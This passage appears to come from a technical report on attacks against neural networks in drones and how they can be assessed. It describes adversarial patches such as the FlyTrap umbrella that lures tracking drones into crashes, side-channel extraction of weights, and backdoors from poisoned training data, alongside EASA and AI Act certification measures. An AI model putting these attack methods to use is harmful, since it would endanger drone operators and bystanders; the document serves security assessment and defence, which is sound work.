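Here f is the network with its weights fixed, P is the patch, and Tₖ describes the size and location at which the program inserts P into the image C. The vertical bars give the distance between the network's output and the false position p̄ₖ. In joint optimisation, each step adjusts the patch's pixels and all the Tₖ together. The optimisation produces a patch to print and a list of places to show it.

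Joint optimisation can get stuck at a mediocre location, so the team also tried a hybrid method that continues the search from random locations. Its error was 42 percent lower on test images, but it took about 30 times as long. In these tests, which all used stored images, the patch worked best with up to four false positions.

In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues then flew two real drones. The attacking drone carried a patch on each of two sides. Its program compared the victim's position with the desired one, chose the most useful patch and location, and flew the drone there. The attacker therefore had to know the victim's position as well as its weights.

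The goal was to make the victim sway between half a metre left and half a metre right of a central point. The team measured its average distance from this path:

| In the flight area with the victim | Average distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| a person, no attacker | 0.57 m |
| the attacking drone, no person | 0.47 m |
| both | 0.34 m |

These figures are weak evidence for the paper's claim of full control. If the sway was regular, a drone that hovered at the central point would have been about 0.32 metres off on average. The lowest figure is also partly luck, because in the second half of that flight the person drew the victim away from the attacker but happened to keep it near the desired path. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the large errors to drag from the patch, which kept the attacking drone slow. PULP-Frontnet is also imprecise without an attack. *Fully Onboard AI-powered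 Human-Drone Pose Estimation* (2021) reports a median position error of 41 centimetres when the drone follows a person.

An attacker may not need an exact copy of the weights. The Crazyflie runs a quantized version of PULP-Frontnet, and Hanfeld and colleagues compared patches calculated on that version with patches calculated on the original floating-point weights. With joint optimisation, the errors on the quantized network were almost the same, at 0.046 for the quantized version's patches and 0.052 for the floating-point ones. When the patch's location was random and fixed, the errors were 0.162 and 0.401 respectively, so using the inexact copy weakened the attack much more.

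Patches can also target networks that more closely resemble classifiers. Hanfeld and colleagues describe earlier white-box attacks on DroNet that changed its steering output and collision score. Those attacks altered single images and pushed the outputs away from the correct values, but the attacker couldn't choose the resulting values.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

The most important recent result is an attack on drones that automatically follow a person. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, shows that an umbrella with a printed pattern can make these drones come too close.

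The operator first marks the person to follow. In each new image, a tracking network draws a box around that person and gives a confidence score. Like PULP-Frontnet, the network estimates a position instead of choosing a category. The control program steers the drone to keep the box in the centre of the image and at its original size. If the box shrinks, the program flies the drone forward, because a person who walks away looks smaller.

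The person being followed opens the umbrella and points it at the drone. The pattern makes the network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, and the drone approaches until that part looks as large as the person did before. If the person is H metres tall, the part is h metres tall and the drone starts at distance d₀, it stops at

d = d₀ · h/H

If the drone starts 12 metres from a person 1.6 metres tall and the box moves to a part 0.6 metres tall, the drone stops 4.5 metres away. To bring it within half a metre, the part would have to be less than 7 centimetres tall, too small for the network to find from 12 metres away. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the approach with computer graphics and calculated a "progressive" pattern that moves the box to smaller and smaller parts as the drone gets closer.

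They tested patterns on their own drone, using four open tracking networks whose weights they knew. They set three thresholds: 9 metres, where a net gun can catch the drone; 6 metres, where an attacker can interfere with some sensors; and half a metre, where a person can hit it with the umbrella. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres in all seven trials, and all but one brought it within 6 metres in all seven. Only the progressive patterns, which they tested on two of the networks, brought it within half a metre, and they did so in every trial.

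But this drone never took off; for safety, an experimenter carried it forward until the box regained its original size. The trials also started at distances from 6 to 12 metres. If the starting distances were one metre apart, four of the seven trials already met the 9-metre criterion before the attack began.

The commercial drones did fly, ten times each, and here the team didn't know the weights.

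| Drone | Weights known? | Real flight? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research drone, progressive patterns | yes | no | within 0.5 m in 100% of trials |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting at 12 m | no | yes | within 9 m in 60%, within 6 m in 30%, no crashes |
| DJI Neo, starting at about 2 m | no | yes | crash in 60% |
| HoverAir X1, starting at about 2 m | no | yes | crash in 80% |

In one flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro moved towards the attacker at 5 m/s while descending at 2.5 m/s. The team caught the same model with a net gun in a separate demonstration. With only ten flights per drone, a result of 60 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 88 percent. Bell reports in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* that the team informed both manufacturers and finished its experiments before 22 December 2025, so later software updates may have changed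 the drones' behaviour.

### How much the weights were worth to the attacker

Only one of the team's umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. The team had calculated its pattern on MixFormer, an open tracking network, without the progressive method. The pattern looks roughly like a standing person. The extended version of the paper, *FlyTrap* (2025), adds two controls. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, and a pattern with similar brightness, calculated on another network, also failed. The pattern itself therefore mattered, not just the umbrella hiding the person.

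Tests on recorded videos allow a fairer comparison between known and unknown weights, because the videos stay the same. Xie and colleagues measured how often a network drew a small, confident box inside the umbrella, and averaged the results over a range of thresholds. The progressive pattern for MixFormer scored 78.7 percent on MixFormer, but progressive patterns averaged only 4 percent on networks they were not calculated on. The human-like pattern scored 42 percent on MixFormer and 18.2 percent on the others. Knowing the weights thus made a large difference, although the lower-scoring pattern was good enough to crash two products.

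An attacker may not need a network to calculate a pattern. Xie and colleagues also edited videos to add umbrellas showing a photograph of the person being followed. When the person and place matched the photograph, these umbrellas scored 36 percent on average, slightly more than patterns calculated without the progressive method. With a different person in a different place, the score fell to 12.6 percent, compared with 34 percent for progressive patterns. The team doesn't report trying a photograph on the commercial drones, so it is unclear whether a simple picture of a person would have worked there too.

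Secrecy can therefore make these attacks less reliable but can't prevent them. It may help more against an attacker who also has to evade a safeguard. One existing defence, PercepGuard, checks whether the box has the shape and movement expected of a pedestrian. On recorded videos, it detected 61 percent of the original attacks on average, but less than 3 percent after the team recalculated the patterns to keep the box in human proportions. For this, the attacker needed to know the tracker's weights and how the check worked.

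### Getting the weights out of a drone

Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy a drone of the same model and reverse-engineer it. They cite research on analysing drones and compiled networks, but they didn't extract a model themselves. There seems to be no published account of anyone recovering a network's weights from a captured or purchased drone. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done so, because armed forces that examine captured drones have good reason to keep the results secret.

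Copying the firmware is feasible on some drones. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) describes how researchers used inexpensive equipment to read the firmware of three Holy Stone models through memory chips and debugging connections. The study does not cover neural networks, but a complete copy of the firmware includes the weights if the developer built them into it.

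*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that an attacker who has a system's files can easily copy weights stored in a standard format. To find weights in firmware, the attacker has to look for large blocks of numbers and work out their format and which layers they belong to. The attacker only has to succeed once, because a copy from one drone works against every other drone with the same weights. An operator can overwrite altered weights with the correct ones, but can't take back a stolen copy. Retraining produces new weights, although the results with unknown weights suggest that some patterns would still work.

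### What encryption protects, and what a running model reveals

With encrypted storage, the drone's permanent memory holds the weights scrambled, and the processor unscrambles them with a key. Someone who copies the memory chip of a switched-off drone cannot read the weights without the key. However, a drone normally has to start without anyone typing a password, so the key is also on board and needs its own protection, for example inside the processor.

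The processor also needs the real weights to run the network. If it keeps them unencrypted in working memory, a program with sufficient privileges can read them. An attacker who can't read the memory may still be able to use a side channel, a physical effect such as power use or radio emission that depends on the numbers a chip is processing. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes such attacks on several microcontrollers.

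*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the graphics processors of two NVIDIA Jetson computers. One of them, the Orin Nano, is also the companion computer on Xie and colleagues' research drone. The attacker needs physical access to the device and must know the network's structure, but not its weights. A probe next to the chip records its electromagnetic signal while the network processes known inputs. The signal depends partly on how many bits are 1 in the number being processed, so the attacker can test guesses for one weight at a time.

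Suppose a neuron multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 3 and 5. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 9 and 15, or 11, 1001 and 1111 in binary, which contain 2, 2 and 4 ones. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 15 and 25, which contain 2, 4 and 3 ones. A signal that is weak for the first two inputs and strong for the third fits a weight of 3. Real measurements are so noisy that the attacker needs hundreds of thousands or millions of them.

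On the older Jetson Nano, recording took ten days, and each 16-bit weight then took about six minutes to calculate. Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters on that board and 316 on the Orin Nano, out of the millions in the network. At that rate, calculating all the weights in a network with 10 million of them, like the trail drone's, would take one computer 114 years, or 1,000 computers about six weeks. The researchers consider a full extraction beyond their own means but think a state or a well-funded company could do it. On an actual drone, the attacker would also need to know the exact pixel values that the camera delivers, which is easier to arrange on a development board.

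Encryption also doesn't hide the network's outputs. The DJI Mini 4 Pro shows its tracking box on the remote control, so an attacker who bought one could film many scenes, record the boxes and train a substitute network to reproduce them. The attacker could then calculate patterns on the substitute, though Xie and colleagues didn't test this.

Shielding the chip or adding electrical noise makes the signal harder to measure. The program can also vary the order of its multiplications, so that the attacker no longer knows which weight a measurement belongs to. Horvath and colleagues warn that masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation, slows the network down, which is a disadvantage on a drone that has to react quickly. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) points out that keeping the software closed is not enough, because the attack worked on NVIDIA's closed-source software.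 NVIDIA responded by advising users to prevent physical access, which is difficult with a drone that anyone can buy or an enemy can shoot down.

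## How the algorithm and the parameters can be assessed

No single check covers both the algorithm and the parameters of a classifier, so an assessor has to collect evidence at every step from the first training image to the latest update. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, by Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes a similar task for airliners, where regulators must assess the software, the training data and the methods used to validate the model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed guidance in a March 2024 concept paper. Most of it concerns accidental errors, but many of its objectives also make an attack harder. The trail drone from 2017 illustrates what these objectives would require.

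### From the training images to the compiled network

EASA wants developers to keep every dataset, and every tool that processed it, under version control, so that they can later retrieve exactly what went into a model. For the trail drone, this would mean listing who recorded each video from the Alps and the Pacific Northwest, and with which camera. A hash of each video and its label, computed soon after recording, would reveal whether someone later swapped the left and right folders, but not whether someone manipulated the footage before it was hashed.

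An assessor can also look at a random sample of images. If 30 percent carry a chessboard, as in the landing-pad experiment, a sample of 20 almost certainly includes one. If only one image in 1,000 carries a mark, the assessor has to look at about 3,000 images for a 95 percent chance of seeing the mark, and then has to recognise it as suspicious.

Assessors can also examine the record of the training run. EASA asks for the curves that show how the error fell during training, and for evidence that the process is reproducible. An assessor who repeats the training with the same data, code and random starting numbers should get a network that behaves almost identically. Small differences in the weights are normal, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A repeated run would reveal a bias that someone edited after training, but not poisoned data,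 because the second network would learn the same backdoor.

The code review has to cover the training script and the conversion tools as well as the flight program. The assessor also compares the network's layers and connections with the approved design, which would expose an added module like the one in the shop robot.

Then come tests of the trained network on images it hasn't seen. EASA discusses mathematical bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error in training and its error in use. One such bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

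gap < √[(d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training images and d measures how flexible the network is. EASA notes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. If d equals PULP-Dronet's roughly 320,000 weights, a favourable assumption, guaranteeing a gap below 10 percentage points takes about 234 million images. Its developers had about 72,000.

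A large separate test set is more practical. With 10,000 independent test images, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than about 1.2 percentage points only 5 percent of the time. But both calculations assume that the images resemble those the drone will meet, and both apply only to the average error rate. If a trigger appears in one image in a million, a network that fails on every such image loses only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy.

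After the network passes these tests, the developer converts it to run on the drone. This means removing the parts used only for training, often storing the weights in fewer bits, and compiling the result for the drone's processor. EASA wants the developer to identify each change, set tolerances for differences in the output, and test the converted network again.

Suppose each of the six scores from the trail drone's converted network may differ from the original network's score by up to 0.02. The steering rule subtracts one score from another in two places and multiplies each result by 10°. Each result can be off by up to 0.04, so the command can be off by at most 10° × 0.04 + 10° × 0.04 = 0.8°. The altered bias in the earlier example raised one score from 0.1 to 0.775, far outside this tolerance. The comparison has to use the file installed on the drone, not the developer's copy.

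A change that acts only when a trigger is present could still pass testing. The assessor can therefore repeat the conversion on another computer and compare the two files bit by bit. This requires a compiler that always produces the same output. Some compilers choose routines by measuring their speed, so two runs can differ even without interference. Identical files show that nobody interfered with this conversion, but they don't rule out a backdoor in the trained network, which would be present in both.

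### What a valid signature proves

After the tests, the developer can sign the files so that the drone accepts only those files. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret, and the drone stores the public one.

A toy example uses 7 as the private key, 3 as the public key, and remainders after division by 33. If the files' hash is 2, the developer computes 2⁷ = 128, and the remainder, 29, is the signature. The drone computes 29³ = 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2. It also calculates the hash of the files, and accepts them because the two values match. If an attacker alters the files and their hash becomes 5, the signature still yields 2, so the drone rejects them. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

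A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. It doesn't show what the weights do. A developer who doesn't know that poisoned images put a backdoor into the weights will still sign them. Someone who steals the private key can also sign altered weights.

The signature should cover code and weights together. If the developer signs them separately, an attacker can combine old weights with new code. Both signatures are then valid even if the code reads the view scores in a different order than the weights produce them, as in the earlier retrained TrailNet example. To prevent this, the developer can sign one list containing the hashes of the program, the weights, the scaling constants and the control settings, along with a version number. The drone then rejects any other combination. It can also reject versions older than the installed one, so that an attacker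 can't reinstall an old release with a known flaw.

Secure boot uses the same check when the computer starts. A small, unchangeable program stored in the processor verifies the next program before starting it. That program verifies the operating system, which verifies the flight software. The chain protects only what each program checks. If it ends at the operating system, an attacker can still replace a weights file on the disk. A drone with a companion computer and a flight controller needs a chain on each.

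Secure boot also can't detect anything that happens after the check. Rowhammer alters weights in working memory, and learning in flight changes them by design.

### Checks in flight and after an update

During the flight, the program can hash the weights in memory again at intervals. An error that appears just after one check can go undetected until the next, so the interval should be shorter than the time a wrong command takes to become dangerous. In the earlier example of the trail drone, that time was less than two seconds.

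EASA's objectives for use in service cover the system's behaviour, not its stored bits. The system should monitor whether its inputs fall within the conditions it was designed for, whether its outputs stay within specified limits, and its level of confidence. EASA acknowledges that monitoring inputs is much harder for images than for a few sensor values. A mark that covers 1 percent of an image and is half as bright as the background it hides lowers the average brightness by only 0.5 percent. As on Kim and Chen's drone, the confidence score is not independent evidence.

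The guidance also calls for recordings that let investigators reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs before an accident. On an aircraft, these should be stored in memory that survives a crash. A drone could also record the hash of its loaded weights, usually only 32 bytes long, so that investigators could at least tell whether it flew with the approved file.

Such records matter because an attack on weights can look like an ordinary mistake. In the experiments described so far, researchers altered weights in simulations, on stored images or on laboratory machines, but never on a drone in service. The results are therefore little evidence of how often such attacks happen outside research. An operator who recovers a crashed drone but has neither a reference hash nor a recording will find no trace of a bit flipped in working memory.

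After an update, some or all of the assessment has to be repeated, and EASA bases the extent on the kind of change. If a certified model is used in a new place, the developer has to check the data again for the new conditions. If it gets a new task, nearly all the data work has to be redone. If only the development tools or the onboard computer change, EASA expects no new data collection. A retrained network needs new evidence, starting with the data, even if its code stays the same.

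The guidance is more lenient for models bought from a supplier. The buyer can rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the training process, if the documentation is good enough. This saves work but means trusting the party best placed to insert a backdoor. The buyer still has to test the deployed model and carry out a security assessment.

### A drone detector as a worked case

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) describes how far a French team got in producing this kind of evidence for a system that detects drones but does not steer them. The system monitors a sensitive site with a radar and a camera on the ground, and a neural network detects intruding drones in the camera images. The team followed part of a draft aviation standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

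The team first described the conditions in which the system must work, such as a drone size of half a metre to one metre across, a time of day between 6 am and 10 pm, and sunny to slightly cloudy weather. It then translated these into measurable image properties, including brightness, object size and position.

This exposed a flaw in the training data. Drones can appear anywhere in the camera's view, but in 70 percent of cases in the original dataset they were in a narrow area at the centre. The network could have learned to look for drones mainly there. The team cropped the images at shifted positions to spread the drones evenly. Together with other alterations, this more than tripled the size of the dataset.

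The team used public as well as private image collections. If an attacker had planted a trigger by adding a mark beside some of the drones, the same method would copy the mark into many of the new sections, and the checks of position, size and brightness would probably not detect it. Belcaid and colleagues don't discuss attacks on the model.

After training, the team wrote the network's structure by hand into a text file and exported the weights to a separate binary file. A program called Darknet used both files to generate the code for the target computer. The files have to match because the program can interpret the weights only with the right structure, which is a practical reason to sign them together.

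The team compared the generated code with the original network in several tests and found similar behaviour, but didn't report the size of the differences or the tolerance allowed. The paper also gives accuracy targets of 80 to 90 percent, depending on the distance, but not the accuracy achieved.

The code for the ordinary processor resembled the network's description closely enough for an assessor to compare the two, but it was too slow. The team said the version for the graphics processor was fast enough, but it relied on a closed NVIDIA library. The team therefore wrote its own routine for the most demanding calculation. This routine was slower than NVIDIA's but still met the time limit, and assessors could inspect its source code. The chain of evidence then extended as far as NVIDIA's drivers.

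The system has 50 milliseconds to detect an object, and for distant drones it divides each image into eight tiles. The fastest reported time is 15 milliseconds, apparently for one tile. At that speed, processing eight tiles one after another would take 120 milliseconds, and the paper doesn't explain how the system meets the 50-millisecond limit.

### What the draft standard leaves out

ED-324/ARP6983 is still unpublished. Belcaid and colleagues expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standard's developers, SAE International and EUROCAE, gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and its working-group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments.

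The presentation puts information security outside the scope of the first issue. The committee approved a separate subgroup for it in July 2025, and the group's report is also still a draft. A developer could therefore meet every objective in the first issue without asking what an attacker might do. Other limits on the scope exclude several of the designs described earlier:

| Case | Position in the draft of August 2025 |
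|---|---|
| Trail drone, trained on labelled images before flight | within the scope, if a failure isn't too severe |
| Landing-pad classifier with poisoned data | training process within the scope, the attack outside it |
| Drone that goes on learning in flight | outside the scope |
| Wan and colleagues' drone, trained by reinforcement learning | outside the scope, planned for a second issue |
| Chosen bit flips in memory | outside the scope as a security matter |

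According to the presentation, the standard also treats supporting hardware, including memory devices, as "random hardware". If this means that assessors count memory faults as random failures, their figures will be of little use in assessing the risk from an attacker who chooses which bits to change.

The severity limit comes from aviation's development assurance levels, which run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure doesn't affect safety. The draft's limit is level C. EASA likewise said in 2024 that it would initially accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B.

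### What the rules require of model parameters

EASA's guidance has three security objectives: identify the risks specific to machine learning, document how to reduce them, and verify that the measures work. It describes three attacks to consider: altered inputs, poisoned data, and repeated queries that reveal how a model behaves. The guidance doesn't list flipped bits in deployed weights, although the general objective is broad enough to include them. EASA concedes that no protection has proved effective in all cases, and wants systems to fail safely when someone attacks them in an unforeseen way.

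EASA mentions a technique called STRIP for verifying robustness against poisoning before a model enters service, but STRIP can detect poisoning only if the test images contain the trigger. It mixes each input with other images and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant, as it would if a trigger decided the answer.

The 2024 guidance also covers only systems that assist people or work under their supervision. EASA (2026) opened a proposed new issue for comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be absent, which would include a drone that steers itself with nobody watching.

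NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives assessors a common vocabulary and a list of threats to work through. It is not a certification rule and does not set criteria that a drone's weights must meet.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of the training data (data poisoning) and of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). A backdoor in the pretrained VGG16 network from which the landing-pad team started would count as model poisoning. A bit flipped in the finished weights fits neither definition, but the article also requires resilience against unauthorised attempts to alter a system's outputs. It doesn't specify how to test any of this. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard, uses the same definitions and is meant to supply objective criteria. Publication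 is planned for 12 January 2027.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to unmanned aircraft covered by EU aviation law. Article 108 instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. In response, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation covered manned and unmanned aviation, and an EASA rulemaking document lists manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected.

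These specifications are not yet in force. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA still had to respond to comments on the first proposal and that a second would adapt the first to individual areas of aviation. SORA, a method for assessing the risk of drone operations, can't replace the specifications in the meantime because, according to Belcaid and colleagues, it does not address machine-learning models in safety-critical systems.

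Some more general security requirements already exist. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) summarises the EU's Part-IS rules, which require many aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety. The rules have applied to design and production organisations within their scope since October 2025. They cover how a company works, so they could lead it to protect its signing key or training data, but they don't set a test for models. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, a baseline standard for AI in any industry, which has 13 principles covering design to end of life and names data poisoning as a risk.

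The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and EU aviation law excludes military aircraft. The tank-following drone, whose enemy has good reason to manipulate what the drone learns, would therefore fall outside both. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, the Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart explain that only national authorities regulate the airworthiness of military aircraft in Europe. These authorities often adapt civil standards, but the engineers warn that EASA's specifications may not be enough for combat.

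### Limits that don't depend on the classifier

Since nobody can yet prove that a large network contains no backdoor, a designer can limit the effects of a wrong classification. A geofence keeps the drone inside a permitted area, and a separate distance sensor can force it to brake before an obstacle. If these limits work regardless of the classifier's output, the assessor has less to prove about the classifier.

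A separate sensor that stops dangerous commands can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a dangerous error is allowed at most once in a million flight hours. A tester needs about three million hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier alone meets this limit. If the sensor misses only one dangerous command in 1,000, the classifier can be allowed to issue one every 1,000 hours. The tester then needs about 3,000 hours without a failure for the classifier and 3,000 successful interventions for the sensor.

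The calculation is valid only if the classifier and the sensor fail independently, and EASA wants developers to check that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. An attacker who controls the weights also invalidates the calculation, because they can make the classifier fail whenever they like. The only protection left is then the sensor, with its one failure in 1,000. The assessor therefore has to test the limit as if every command from the classifier were hostile.

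For a geofence, this means starting to brake early enough. A drone at speed v that reacts after time t and brakes at a rate a needs

s = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the drone needs 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres to stop. The fence has to act at least that far before the real boundary, and further if the position is uncertain. A false GPS signal can defeat a fence that relies on GPS, and the trail drone had no GPS. A fence also doesn't protect the drone from a tree inside it.

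A distance sensor covers that case. In the Crazyflie's braking test, the drone needed about 1.1 metres to stop from 1.41 m/s. A forward sensor that forced the same braking at 1.3 metres would have stopped it about 20 centimetres short of the obstacle, whatever the network's collision score. But the sensor would have to be connected to the flight controller, not to the computer that runs the network. The braking rule would also have to stay active while the network steers, unlike PX4's collision prevention. The rule itself needs protection too, because voltage faults can disrupt conventional safety code.

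Such limits can also interfere with the mission. On a trail 1.5 metres wide, the trees may stand 75 centimetres to either side of the drone, so a sensor that stopped it within 1.3 metres of anything would keep it from flying at all. The designer has to narrow the sensor's view or have the drone fly more slowly with a smaller margin.

Some functions have no simple independent check. Belcaid and colleagues want to add one to their drone detector but call this a challenge because the task depends essentially on images. A distance sensor can reveal that a classifier's "path clear" output is wrong, but it can't distinguish a drone from a bird.

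Limits on movement also don't protect the mission. A drone that hovers because it no longer recognises a tank stays inside its geofence and hits nothing, so the assessor still needs evidence about the weights.
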